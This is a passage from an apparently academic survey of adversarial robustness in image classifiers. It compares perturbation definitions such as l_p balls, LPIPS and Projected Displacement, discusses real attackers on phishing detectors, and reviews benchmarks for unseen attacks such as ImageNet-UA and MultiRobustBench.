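| PGD training, l_infinity budget 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |

Every robust model did worse than the ordinary one. The PGD model's first and last figures are for changes outside the budget it trained on. Figures are lower in the 0.3 column than in the 0.4 column because a smaller change is less likely to alter a model's output, even when it alters the label.

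Certificates do not prevent this problem. One defence has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under any l_infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the automatic attack had changed at this budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers many changed images for which the original label is no longer right.

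Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a model can ignore such changes and still classify clean digits well because the data contain features that are too robust. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 leave this clue intact, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

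All these experiments used MNIST, where models can withstand unusually large changes. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which l_infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, and some defences have been designed for changes of 32/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below both, so it probably preserves nearly all labels. But there is little room to enlarge the ball to include harmless changes such as the one-pixel shift.

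### Why no simple distance works

Suppose the closest image of another class is at a distance of 5 from x, and a harmless shift of x is at a distance of 8. Any budget large enough to include the shift also includes the image of the other class, so a model can pass the test only by mislabelling that image. A budget below 5 avoids this problem but leaves the shift untested.

To avoid them, a distance would have to place every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned, and prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Their proof is that anyone with an aligned distance and one labelled example per class could classify every image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

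On photographs, l_2 fails badly as an aligned distance. In one ImageNet picture, a change with an l_2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. This swap lies outside the usual ball, since its length is almost ten times the l_2 budget of 2 used in the ImageNet tests of several norms. But if the object is small, an attacker can cover it with a much smaller change.

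The result about aligned distances rules out a perfect definition, but a better approximation than an l_p norm may still exist.

### Sets based on what people notice

One approach is to allow a specific kind of change that people barely notice, even when it alters many pixel values a lot.

**Spatial shifts.** StAdv, short for spatially transformed adversarial examples, moves pixels by small arrows, as the elastic warping attack does. If the arrow at pixel i is (a_i, b_i), the attack adds a penalty to its objective:

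sum over neighbouring pixels i and j of √((a_i − a_j)² + (b_i − b_j)²).

The penalty keeps neighbouring arrows similar, so it allows the one-pixel shift that l_infinity forbids. Moving the whole picture by any distance adds no penalty, because all the arrows are the same, so a test also needs a limit on the arrows' length.

**Recolouring.** ReColorAdv picks one function that maps each colour to a new colour, and applies it to the whole image. No component of a colour may change by more than a fixed limit, and similar colours have to change in similar ways. An attacker could make every red pixel in a photograph slightly more orange, by more than 8/255. But pixels of exactly the same red must all change in the same way, so the attacker can't add the faint noise of a normal l_infinity attack.

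**Wasserstein distance.** This treats an image's brightness as a pile of sand and measures the work needed to rearrange it. Let Π_ij be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between two images is

the minimum over Π of the sum of Π_ij × C_ij,

where the amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its old brightness and the amounts arriving must add up to its new brightness. Take a row of five pixels in which only the first is lit, with a brightness of 1. If the bright dot moves to the second pixel, the Wasserstein distance is 1, and if it moves to the fifth, the distance is 4. In both cases the change has an l_2 length of √2 and an l_infinity size of 1. A Wasserstein ball can therefore allow the short move and forbid the long one, which no l_p ball can do. But the total brightness has to stay the same, so the set forbids brightening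 the whole image even slightly. Projection onto the set also needs an iterative algorithm.

**LPIPS.** These three sets each cover one kind of change. LPIPS is an attempt to cover everything that looks similar. It runs both images through a trained network and compares the features inside. At each position (h, w) in layer l, the network produces a list of feature values. Let φ_l(h, w) be this list for the first image, scaled to length 1, and φ′_l(h, w) the list for the second. With H_l × W_l positions in the layer, the distance is

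d(x, x′) = sum over layers l of 1/(H_l W_l) × sum over h and w of ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(h, w) − φ′_l(h, w))‖².

The weights w_l come from human judgements about which of two altered images looks more like the original. Suppose there is one layer with one position, two features and weights of 1. If the features are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

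The perturbation set contains every image within distance ε of the original. The changes can include a slight blur, a small shift and a change of colour, alone or together, as long as the features stay similar. Some defences train models on this set to try to make them resist many kinds of attack.

An attacker can fool a learned distance in the same way as a classifier, which is a serious weakness. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, note that researchers have attacked neural distances successfully. If an attacker finds an image that looks quite different from the original but has nearly the same features, the set of allowed images includes it, even though its correct label may have changed. The distance can also be wrong without an attacker, for instance on medical scans when its network learned from everyday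 photographs.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) add that the reasoning is circular, because such a distance is partly meant to measure the robustness of the methods it relies on. The set is also hard to search, because it is not convex and projection onto it is slow and approximate.

### Making changes towards another class cost more

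Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that needs no trained network. An l_p ball limits only the size of a change. Their measure, Projected Displacement (PD), also depends on the change's direction (anisotropy) and the starting image (locality). A change scores higher if it moves the image towards another class.

They first pick 50 representative training images from each class. Let z be one of these images, from a different class than x. The threat of a change δ is

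PD(x, δ) = maximum over z of max(⟨δ, z − x⟩, 0) / (β‖z − x‖²), with β = 1/2,

where ⟨δ, z − x⟩ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Apart from β, the fraction shows how much of the way to z the change covers. A threshold of 1 therefore forbids changes that go more than halfway towards any stored image of another class.

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the idea with images of only two numbers and a boundary between two classes. Two points are equally far from x, but the one in the direction of the boundary has a higher threat. For example, let x = (0, 0) and let the only stored image of another class be z = (4, 0).

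| Change δ | l_2 length | PD threat |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), towards z | 3 | 1.5 |
| (1, 3), mostly sideways | 3.16 | 0.5 |
| (0, 3), sideways | 3 | 0 |
| (−3, 0), away from z | 3 | 0 |

The threat of a change also depends on the starting point. A change of (1, 0) has a threat of 0.5 at x = (0, 0), but 1 at x = (2, 0), which is closer to z.

An idealised version divides by the distance to the true class boundary instead of half the distance to a stored image. A perfect classifier always passes this version of the test at a threshold of 1. If x + δ belongs to another class, δ is longer than the distance to the boundary in that direction, so its threat exceeds 1 and δ is excluded from the set. Computing this version would require the true label of every possible image, as expected from the result about aligned distances. The practical version has no such guarantee, and β = 1/2 is a rule of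 thumb.

However, the practical set is convex. Each stored image rules out everything beyond a flat boundary, and on ImageNet the set is bounded by about 50,000 of these. An attack can return to the set quickly by shrinking δ until its threat is at the limit, or it can use a slower iterative method to find the nearest allowed point.

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. For comparison, they used changes that certainly alter the label, each computed as the difference between two pictures of different classes. They found that some PD thresholds exclude these changes and still allow most of the corruptions. The same was true of DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements of similarity, but not of the l_infinity norm. The table gives their results for one picture of a lionfish, with each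 corruption at severity 5. The columns have different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Change | l_infinity | DreamSim | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| replaced by another class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| motion blur | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| brightness | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| fog | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
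| snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Adding noise is almost as large a change in the l_infinity norm as replacing the fish. PD clearly separates the two, but a threshold of 1 would forbid brightening, fog and snow. Muthukumar and colleagues explain this by saying that heavy weather and digital effects tend to remove most of the information in a picture. That is less convincing for brightening, which is a small change as measured by DreamSim. A likelier reason is that many pictures of other classes are brighter than this one, so brightening it moves it towards them. Muthukumar and colleagues' explanation is also less convincing for snow, because paid raters could still label most pictures with optimised snow.

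Replacing a whole picture is also easy to detect. Pasting a pineapple over a small goldfinch changes the label but may move the picture only slightly towards any stored image, and the experiments did not test such changes.

Muthukumar and colleagues then attacked published ImageNet models using l_infinity changes of up to 16/255, with and without a limit on PD. With the limit, accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best model and from 4% to 17% for a transformer called XCiT-L12. They see this as a sign that the new set leaves out unsafe changes, but accuracy under the strongest attack can never fall when the set of allowed changes shrinks, whichever changes are removed. To apply the limit, they ran the normal attack and then projected its result onto the smaller set. This can weaken the attack, as clipping a finished l_1 attack can, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect a poor search.

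A user can adapt PD to a task. One variant counts only changes to the main object, so altering the background has a threat of zero. Another assigns a higher threat to changes between similar classes. Its set of allowed changes then consists mainly of ones that should not make a model confuse very different classes, such as a foxhound and a fire engine, and includes fewer changes between two breeds of hound.

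### What is the attacker free to do?

The definitions so far start from the image, but Gilmer and colleagues start by asking what an attacker with a real goal would have to leave unchanged. They distinguish five cases.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| a given input with changes nobody can detect | no convincing example found |
| a given input with any changes that keep its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
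| any input that looks genuine | a disguise that fools face recognition while guards are watching |
| any input that carries a certain content or function | spam, or malware that still works |
| anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone |

In the first two cases, the attacker has to change a given input. In the others, the attacker can build one from scratch, so there is no change to measure. Small l_p balls come closest to the first case, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system to attack. Some attacks can use larger changes, since people who watch a pirated match put up with a cropped picture or a large border.

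The attacker may also have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign or covering it with a bag takes less effort than designing stickers that fool a self-driving car. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes a mistake. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this attack more effective. For example, Mądry and colleagues' PGD training raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 12.7%, which makes the robust network an easier target for an attacker who can choose among images.

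Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in part. He thought the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear and how easily they can find and repeat an error. Suppose the ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies no images correctly under attack and the robust one classifies 45.8% correctly. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the images.

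Gilmer and colleagues also tested an attacker who only has to preserve the content of the image. They took Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best defence against l_infinity changes on that data set, and altered only background pixels at least a short distance from the digit. The network's accuracy fell to zero, although the digits remained easy to read. Drawing a random straight line across the image also fooled the network, taking a median of six tries and requiring no knowledge of the model.

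### A case for small changes: ad blocking

A few months later, in *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) considered small changes entirely appropriate for attacks on ad blockers that recognise adverts by their appearance. The classifier runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download and study it, which gives the network white-box access. The network has to get a particular advert past the classifier and can't keep trying new adverts until one succeeds. It also wants users not to notice the changes, since annoying them would defeat its purpose.

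The attacks succeeded every time against seven visual detectors. Some detectors look at a screenshot of the whole page, and the ad network does not control what surrounds its advert, so the attack on them uses a single pattern that works on nearly any combination of page and advert. In another attack, one user uploaded an altered picture to a social network, and the ad blocker then hid a different user's post.

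This is a realistic use of small changes, though the limit is less strict than an l_p ball. An advertiser could presumably also accept a visible border or a new background, as long as the advert remained attractive.

### How do real attackers work?

Attackers may not use optimised changes, even if they would benefit from them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a small number of the others and found evasion techniques that have been known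 for decades.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so query counts alone don't measure all the effort an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave the cost of an attack in dollars.

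Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title. Their phishing sample contains only pages that the detector flagged as uncertain, so it may miss well-optimised pages. Such a page might have been confidently labelled harmless and never reached the people who check uncertain cases.

Newer work fills part of this gap by starting from pages already reported as phishing. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers removed the login form that a detector looks for, or imitated the logos of harmless sites. Others used simpler tricks, such as deleting the logo, changing its colour, or writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals. The detectors were also vulnerable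 to optimised changes that Ji and colleagues made, and these transferred between detectors. So attackers' use of simple methods does not mean that optimised ones would fail.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points out that a phishing page must convince its victim as well as evade the detector. The natural perturbation set for phishing is therefore every page that people would still trust. This set includes changes much larger than any l_p budget allows, but excludes some small ones, such as a misspelt brand name.

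*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers trying to evade network intrusion detectors cannot see the model's gradients or query it freely, and that the features of network traffic depend on each other too strongly to change at will. It also repeats a claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, so it adds little independent evidence on that point.

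The evidence covers mainly phishing, spam and similar abuse, where attackers have easy alternatives. It is weaker for targets that justify more effort, and the data on real pages end in 2023. A defender can reasonably prioritise simple changes, but cannot rule out optimised ones.

### The defence of l_p balls

One reason to keep l_p balls despite these objections is that they are exact. A norm and a budget fully determine which changes are allowed, and anyone can quickly check whether an image is within the budget. A budget of 8/255 means the same thing in every laboratory, whereas a snow budget depends on the renderer and an LPIPS budget depends on the network.

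Specifying which changes an attacker may make makes results comparable. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe l_p constraints as tractable but incomplete. They blame a decade of flawed defences more on poor evaluation than on the choice of threat model. They fear that language model researchers will repeat these mistakes and be less likely to notice them, because both the constraints and the definition of success are vaguer.

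A ball also allows a useful check on the attack. If the budget is large enough for the attacker to replace the whole image, every defence must fail, so if a defence still seems to work, the attack is broken. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not carry over to language models, because automatic attacks on them often fail even with no limit on the changes.

Robustness to small l_p changes can also serve as a minimum requirement. An attacker who may edit an image file in any way that keeps its content may also change each pixel value by up to 8/255, so a model that fails inside that l_p ball also fails against this attacker. This reasoning does not apply to physical attacks such as printed patches.

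Passing an l_p robustness test is much less informative than failing one. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and the others who introduced the l_p problem meant it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. The best defences instead train directly on perturbations from the chosen l_p ball, and they have mostly been robust only to perturbations inside it.

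## How can a model be tested on attacks unseen in training?

An unseen perturbation, which some researchers call "unforeseen", is a kind of change that the defender did not use in building the model. Nobody can list all of them, because any change that keeps the correct label could be one, including kinds not yet invented. Researchers therefore publish a finite sample of attacks, ask defenders not to train on them, and use accuracy on these attacks to estimate accuracy on unseen attacks in general.

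Machine learning researchers also hold out photographs for testing, but those usually come at random from the same source as the training photographs. Researchers cannot draw attacks at random from all possible attacks. Even if they could, a small sample could miss serious weaknesses. A model vulnerable to 31% of all kinds of attack would still have about a 5% chance of withstanding eight random ones, since 0.69^8 is about 0.05. In practice, researchers also tend to hold out attacks that are easy to optimise with gradients.

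ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that includes the optimised snow and blur described earlier, follows this protocol. The later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* gives the attacker white-box access, requires the defence to let the attacker compute gradients, and bars the defender from using the test attacks. The test consists of eight core attacks, and defenders may use the other eleven to tune their methods.

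### What did the defender know?

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes what a defender knows by comparing two sets of attacks. K contains the attacks that can occur in the test, and K_learner contains those the defender used information about.

| Setting | Relation between the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| full knowledge | K_learner equals K | training and testing on the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity balls |
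| partial knowledge | the sets overlap, but are not equal | training on l_infinity changes, testing on any change that keeps the label |
| no knowledge | the sets have nothing in common | training on small l_p changes, testing only on patches |

Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic setting for image classification, because attackers can invent new attacks but can also keep using old ones. On this view, a good test should include some attacks the defender trained on.

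MultiRobustBench counts each of its nine types of attack at each of 20 strengths as a separate attack, so with clean images there are 181 test conditions. Training a model on l_2 changes of up to 0.5 covers five of these conditions (2.8%): clean images and l_2 attacks of size 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. None of the 16 models in the original study had been trained on all the attacks.

This count can understate what a model was trained on. Training on all changes within a small LPIPS distance also covers some slight shifts and recolourings, but the benchmark counts only the LPIPS attacks and the clean images as seen. The nine types leave out few-pixel attacks and patches, so a good score doesn't show robustness to them.

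### UAR and UA2

An accuracy of 30% under attack may be poor or excellent, depending on how hard the attack is. The earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* therefore compares a model with others that trained on the attack in question. For an attack A at six sizes ε_1 to ε_6, the Unforeseen Attack Robustness of a model M is

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of M's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the reference accuracies at the six sizes).

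The reference accuracy at each size is the best that a fixed architecture reached after adversarial training against A. The training budget may differ from the test size, since that sometimes gives higher accuracy. Here are the published reference accuracies (%) for snow on ImageNet-100, next to an invented model's accuracies.

| Size of the snow attack | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Sum |
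|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 409.1 |
| Invented model | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 285 |

The model's UAR for snow is 100 × 285 / 409.1, or about 70. A score near 100 would mean the model does about as well as a defence built with knowledge of the attack. The benchmark's overall score is the mean UAR over six attacks: l_1, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image with striped patterns.

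Testing six sizes guards against a misleading choice of budget. A network trained on l_2 changes seemed to resist elastic warping well when the warps were small, but tests with large warps showed that its robustness did not carry over. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, too narrow a range of sizes can even reverse a conclusion.

The later version of the benchmark replaced UAR with a simpler score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2. This is the eight-attack average already used above for optimised corruptions, with each attack at one size. There are low, medium and high versions, and the main results use the medium one. For a ResNet-50 trained against l_2 attacks, the eight accuracies, from highest to lowest, are:

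| JPEG | Wood | Snow | Glitch | Elastic | Pixel | Gabor | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.7 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The eight accuracies add up to 111.1, so UA2 is 111.1 / 8 = 13.9%. This takes eight evaluations instead of 36 and needs no reference models. But UA2 does not correct for differences in difficulty between attacks, and it depends on the chosen attack sizes. Another method is to search for the smallest change to each image that makes the model misclassify it, which gives the accuracy at every size at once. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds ensembles of these minimum-norm attacks, and MultiRobustBench uses a binary search over attack strength for the same purpose.

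### The competitiveness ratio

MultiRobustBench also compares models with a defender who knew the attack, but it does so separately for every attack and strength. Let acc(h, P) be the accuracy of model h under attack P, and let acc*(P) be the best accuracy that any model can reach. The competitiveness ratio has two forms:

average ratio = 100 × mean over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

worst-case ratio = 100 × minimum over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P).

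Nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training ResNet-18 networks on each attack. A larger model can therefore score above 100 on an attack. This invented example has three attacks, with the ratios in brackets.

| Attack | Reference accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 72 (0.90) | 48 (0.60) |
| 2 | 50 | 40 (0.80) | 25 (0.50) |
| 3 | 40 | 2 (0.05) | 16 (0.40) |
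| Average ratio | | 58 | 50 |
| Worst-case ratio | | 5 | 40 |

Dividing by the reference accuracy stops a very hard attack from dominating the worst case. If a specialised model keeps only 12% accuracy under some attack, a model that keeps 9% has done well, and its ratio is 75%. But when the reference is low, small differences in accuracy change the ratio a lot. A model that keeps 6% would have a ratio of 50%.

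UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing. Averaging the separate ratios instead would give strong attacks more weight. In the snow example, losing 20 points of accuracy at any one of the six sizes lowers UAR by 4.9 points. The same loss would lower the average ratio by 4.0 points at the smallest size and by 8.1 at the largest.

### The stability constant

Suppose a defender trains on l_2 changes of up to 0.50 and an attacker uses 0.51. Accuracy should hardly change. The stability constant measures how far a model falls short of this when it moves from an attack it has seen to another of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained on it. The constant is the largest value of

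|acc(h, P_1) − acc(h, P_2)| / |s(P_1) − s(P_2)|,

where P_1 is an attack from the defender's training, P_2 is any attack in the test, and their difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. For example, let P_1 have a difficulty of 30% and P_2 a difficulty of 32%. If the model keeps 68% accuracy under P_1 but only 28% under P_2, this pair gives 40 / 2 = 20. Lower values are better.

The published constants range from 1.75 to 5,823, and these extremes reflect the formula more than the models. Accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a value of 5,823 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by less than 0.02 points. That is fewer than two of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and a slightly different reference network could change the result completely. The model with a constant of 1.75 was trained on no attacks, so its only starting point is clean images, and few attacks are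 within 3 points of those in difficulty. Its constant fell to zero when Dai and colleagues narrowed the limit to 1 point.

The MultiRobustBench website advises comparing stability constants only between defences trained on the same threat model. Even then, the size of the accuracy drop is probably more informative than the ratio.

### How l_p training does on unseen attacks

The earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* reports a 2019–2020 study that adversarially trained 48 models on ImageNet-100 and tested them against eight attacks. The table shows some of the results, with budgets on the 0–255 scale. "Unseen" is the mean UAR over the six held-out attacks.

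| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, l_infinity | UAR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l_infinity, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l_infinity, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l_infinity, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l_infinity, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l_2, budget 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| l_2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l_2, budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

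A small amount of l_infinity training triples the score on unseen attacks. But beyond a budget of 8, the model gets better at resisting l_infinity attacks and worse at resisting the others. A developer who tested only with l_infinity attacks would miss this decline. Between budgets of 8 and 32, the unseen score falls by a quarter, from 42.2 to 31.8, while clean accuracy falls by about a ninth, so lower clean accuracy can explain only part of the decline. The paper suggests that the model has fitted l_infinity changes too closely.

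The best l_2 model scores 50.7. The l_infinity model with a budget of 16 scores 37.5 and has lower clean accuracy. Training on both norms together took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. All these scores are far below what a model can achieve when the attack is known. For each attack, the best model in the study had a UAR above 80, and often above 90.

One of the six held-out attacks is l_1. Including it may favour l_2 training, because Croce and Hein's l_2-trained network also withstood l_1 attacks better than their l_infinity-trained one.

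### The ImageNet-UA baselines

The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* tested many more architectures on the full ImageNet. The table gives accuracies as percentages, and the last column shows the lowest of the eight accuracies that make up UA2.

| Model and training | Clean | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, l_infinity (8/255) | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
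| ResNet-50, l_2 (5) | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Swin-base, ordinary | 85.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, l_infinity (4/255) | 76.1 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, l_infinity (4/255) | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Newer architectures help even without adversarial training. Swin-base and ConvNeXt-V2-large both beat the l_2-trained ResNet-50, although l_infinity attacks reduce their accuracy to zero. UA2 also rises with model size, from 9.8% for a normally trained ConvNeXt-V2 with 29 million parameters to 19.1% for one with 198 million. But adversarial training still helps a lot when the architecture is the same. A normally trained ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scores 9.7%, compared with 22.3% for the l_infinity-trained ConvNeXt-base. DINOv2 has the best score, but it was measured with plain PGD attacks and may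 be too high.

The paper recommends l_2 training as the stronger baseline because it beats l_infinity training on the ResNet-50. All of that lead comes from the JPEG attack, under which the l_2 network keeps 39.7% accuracy and the l_infinity network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. The lead also disappears on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark when the training set includes many generated images, with l_2 training scoring 51.2% and l_infinity training 51.5%.

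UA2 depends much more on which attacks are chosen than on the random seed used to run them. Testing the l_2 network with five random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 0.04 points. But the network's accuracies on the eight attacks vary so widely that their average would have a standard error of about 4 points if the attacks were a random sample of all attacks.

### The MultiRobustBench results

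Dai and colleagues ran 2,880 evaluations on CIFAR-10, testing each of 16 models against 180 attacks. The best average ratio was 67.76, and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30.

The model with the best average was trained on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks with extra data. A model trained only on l_2 attacks of size up to 0.5, with a million synthetic images, came second with an average of 65.44. So l_2 training is a strong baseline on this benchmark too, at least by the average.

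The worst-case results are extremely low. For each of the 16 models, some attack in the test reduces accuracy to 3.3% or less. A program that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack. Since the reference accuracy is never above 100%, this program's worst-case ratio would be at least 10, three times the best score on the leaderboard. Training can lower this score. An untrained network guesses at random and starts at about 10%, and its worst-case ratio drops quickly as it learns features that some attack can exploit.

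Most models did worst on the two attacks that move pixels, elastic warping and StAdv. When Dai and colleagues averaged the ratio over the strengths of each attack, no model scored above 38.48 for elastic warping or 50.35 for StAdv.

### Average or worst case?

The three models with the highest worst-case ratios, which used methods designed for unseen attacks, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average ratio. They also had the lowest clean accuracy on the leaderboard, at about 72%. The two rankings differ because success on many attacks can make up for failure on one in an average, as for model A in the example above. The worst-case ratio depends on a single attack, so improvements on the other 180 conditions leave it unchanged. More training data raised the average ratio of l_2-trained networks but lowered their worst-case ratio.

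An average suits a defender who knows roughly how often each attack will occur and for whom all errors are about equally harmful. A photo service might see many recoloured or compressed uploads and few warped ones, and could weight the attacks accordingly. MultiRobustBench gives all its attacks equal weight, which is not a realistic forecast of how often each will occur. A third of them are l_1, l_2 or l_infinity changes, so a model that resists those well has an advantage. UA2 has the same limitation, although within each type of attack it assumes the attacker searches for the worst settings.

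If the attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works, the worst case matters more than the average. Suppose model A guards a system and classifies 38% of attacked images correctly when attackers use the three attacks equally often. Once they notice that attack 3 nearly always succeeds, they will switch to it, and model A's accuracy will drop to 2%. Model B classifies only about 30% correctly under the equal mix, but its accuracy is at least 16% against each of the three attacks.

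Even the worst-case ratio can overstate a model's robustness, because it assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every image. Union accuracy allows a different attack for each image, but one very strong attack can bring every model's union accuracy close to zero, making it hard to tell good defences from bad ones.

As long as every model has a worst-case ratio below 4, the leaderboard's worst-case ranking is little help in choosing between them. The average and the separate scores for each attack are more useful. However, a developer who claims that a model is safe against attackers in general has to support that claim with the worst-case result.

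### Does a published hold-out stay unseen?

Once researchers publish a set of attacks with code, anyone can train on it. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 21 attacks, 17 of them from ImageNet-UA, including all eight of its core attacks. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the 18 attacks outside the l_p family rose from 35.9% to 50.7%. This result is valid for a defender who knows all the attacks in advance, but it does not show how accurate the model would be on unseen attacks.

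In another experiment, they added the attacks to training in six groups of three. Robustness to two of the groups clearly improved once training included them. A model trained on the core attacks can therefore have a high UA2 without being more robust to unseen attacks, so its score shouldn't be ranked with the baselines above.

A hold-out can also lose its value when everyone obeys the rule, because researchers see the scores and keep the ideas that raise them. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a defence that are equally good against unseen attacks, and their scores on the eight core attacks scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest-scoring variant will appear about 5.6 points better than it is. The eleven tuning attacks in ImageNet-UA reduce this problem, but some resemble the core ones. For example, tuning on fog may favour defences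 that also cope with snow.

One remedy is to record when the defender learned of each attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge set that contains every attack discovered up to time t. The defender has to limit the union error over all attacks in the set, but a looser limit applies for a fixed period after a new attack appears. A defender might accept an error rate of 80% for the first 30 days and 50% after that. Each attack is unseen when it first appears, so the model's accuracy against it that day is a fair measure of performance on an unseen attack. The paper's experiments simulate this process with known attacks, including the eight core ones from ImageNet-UA.

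Properly testing a model on unseen attacks requires someone to keep inventing new ones. The MultiRobustBench website lists the same nine attack types, at the same number of strengths, as the 2023 paper. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey, concludes that average robustness to several attacks is improving but worst-case robustness remains an open problem. The worst-case conclusion is based on the 2023 scores, so it is not evidence about newer models.

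## Which defences carry over to unseen attacks?

Training against l_2 attacks gives some protection against other kinds of change, so a method designed for unseen attacks should at least outperform it. Some of these methods train on a broader set of changes or make the model less sensitive to changes in general. Others let the model refuse to answer, or update the model once a new attack appears.

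### Training on everything that looks similar

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which replaces the l_p ball in adversarial training with the set of all images within a small LPIPS distance of the original. A model that withstands every change too small for people to notice should also withstand such changes from unseen attacks.

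Projection onto the LPIPS set is slow, so the main attack, LPA (Lagrangian Perceptual Attack), uses a penalty instead. Let m(x′) be the model's margin on an altered image x′, d(x, x′) its LPIPS distance from the original, and ε the largest distance allowed. LPA looks for the x′ that maximises

−m(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the allowed set and grows steadily outside it. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, an image at distance 0.6 has a penalty of 1. The full attack tries several values of λ and finishes by projecting onto the set, which takes too long to do for every training batch. PAT therefore trains like this:

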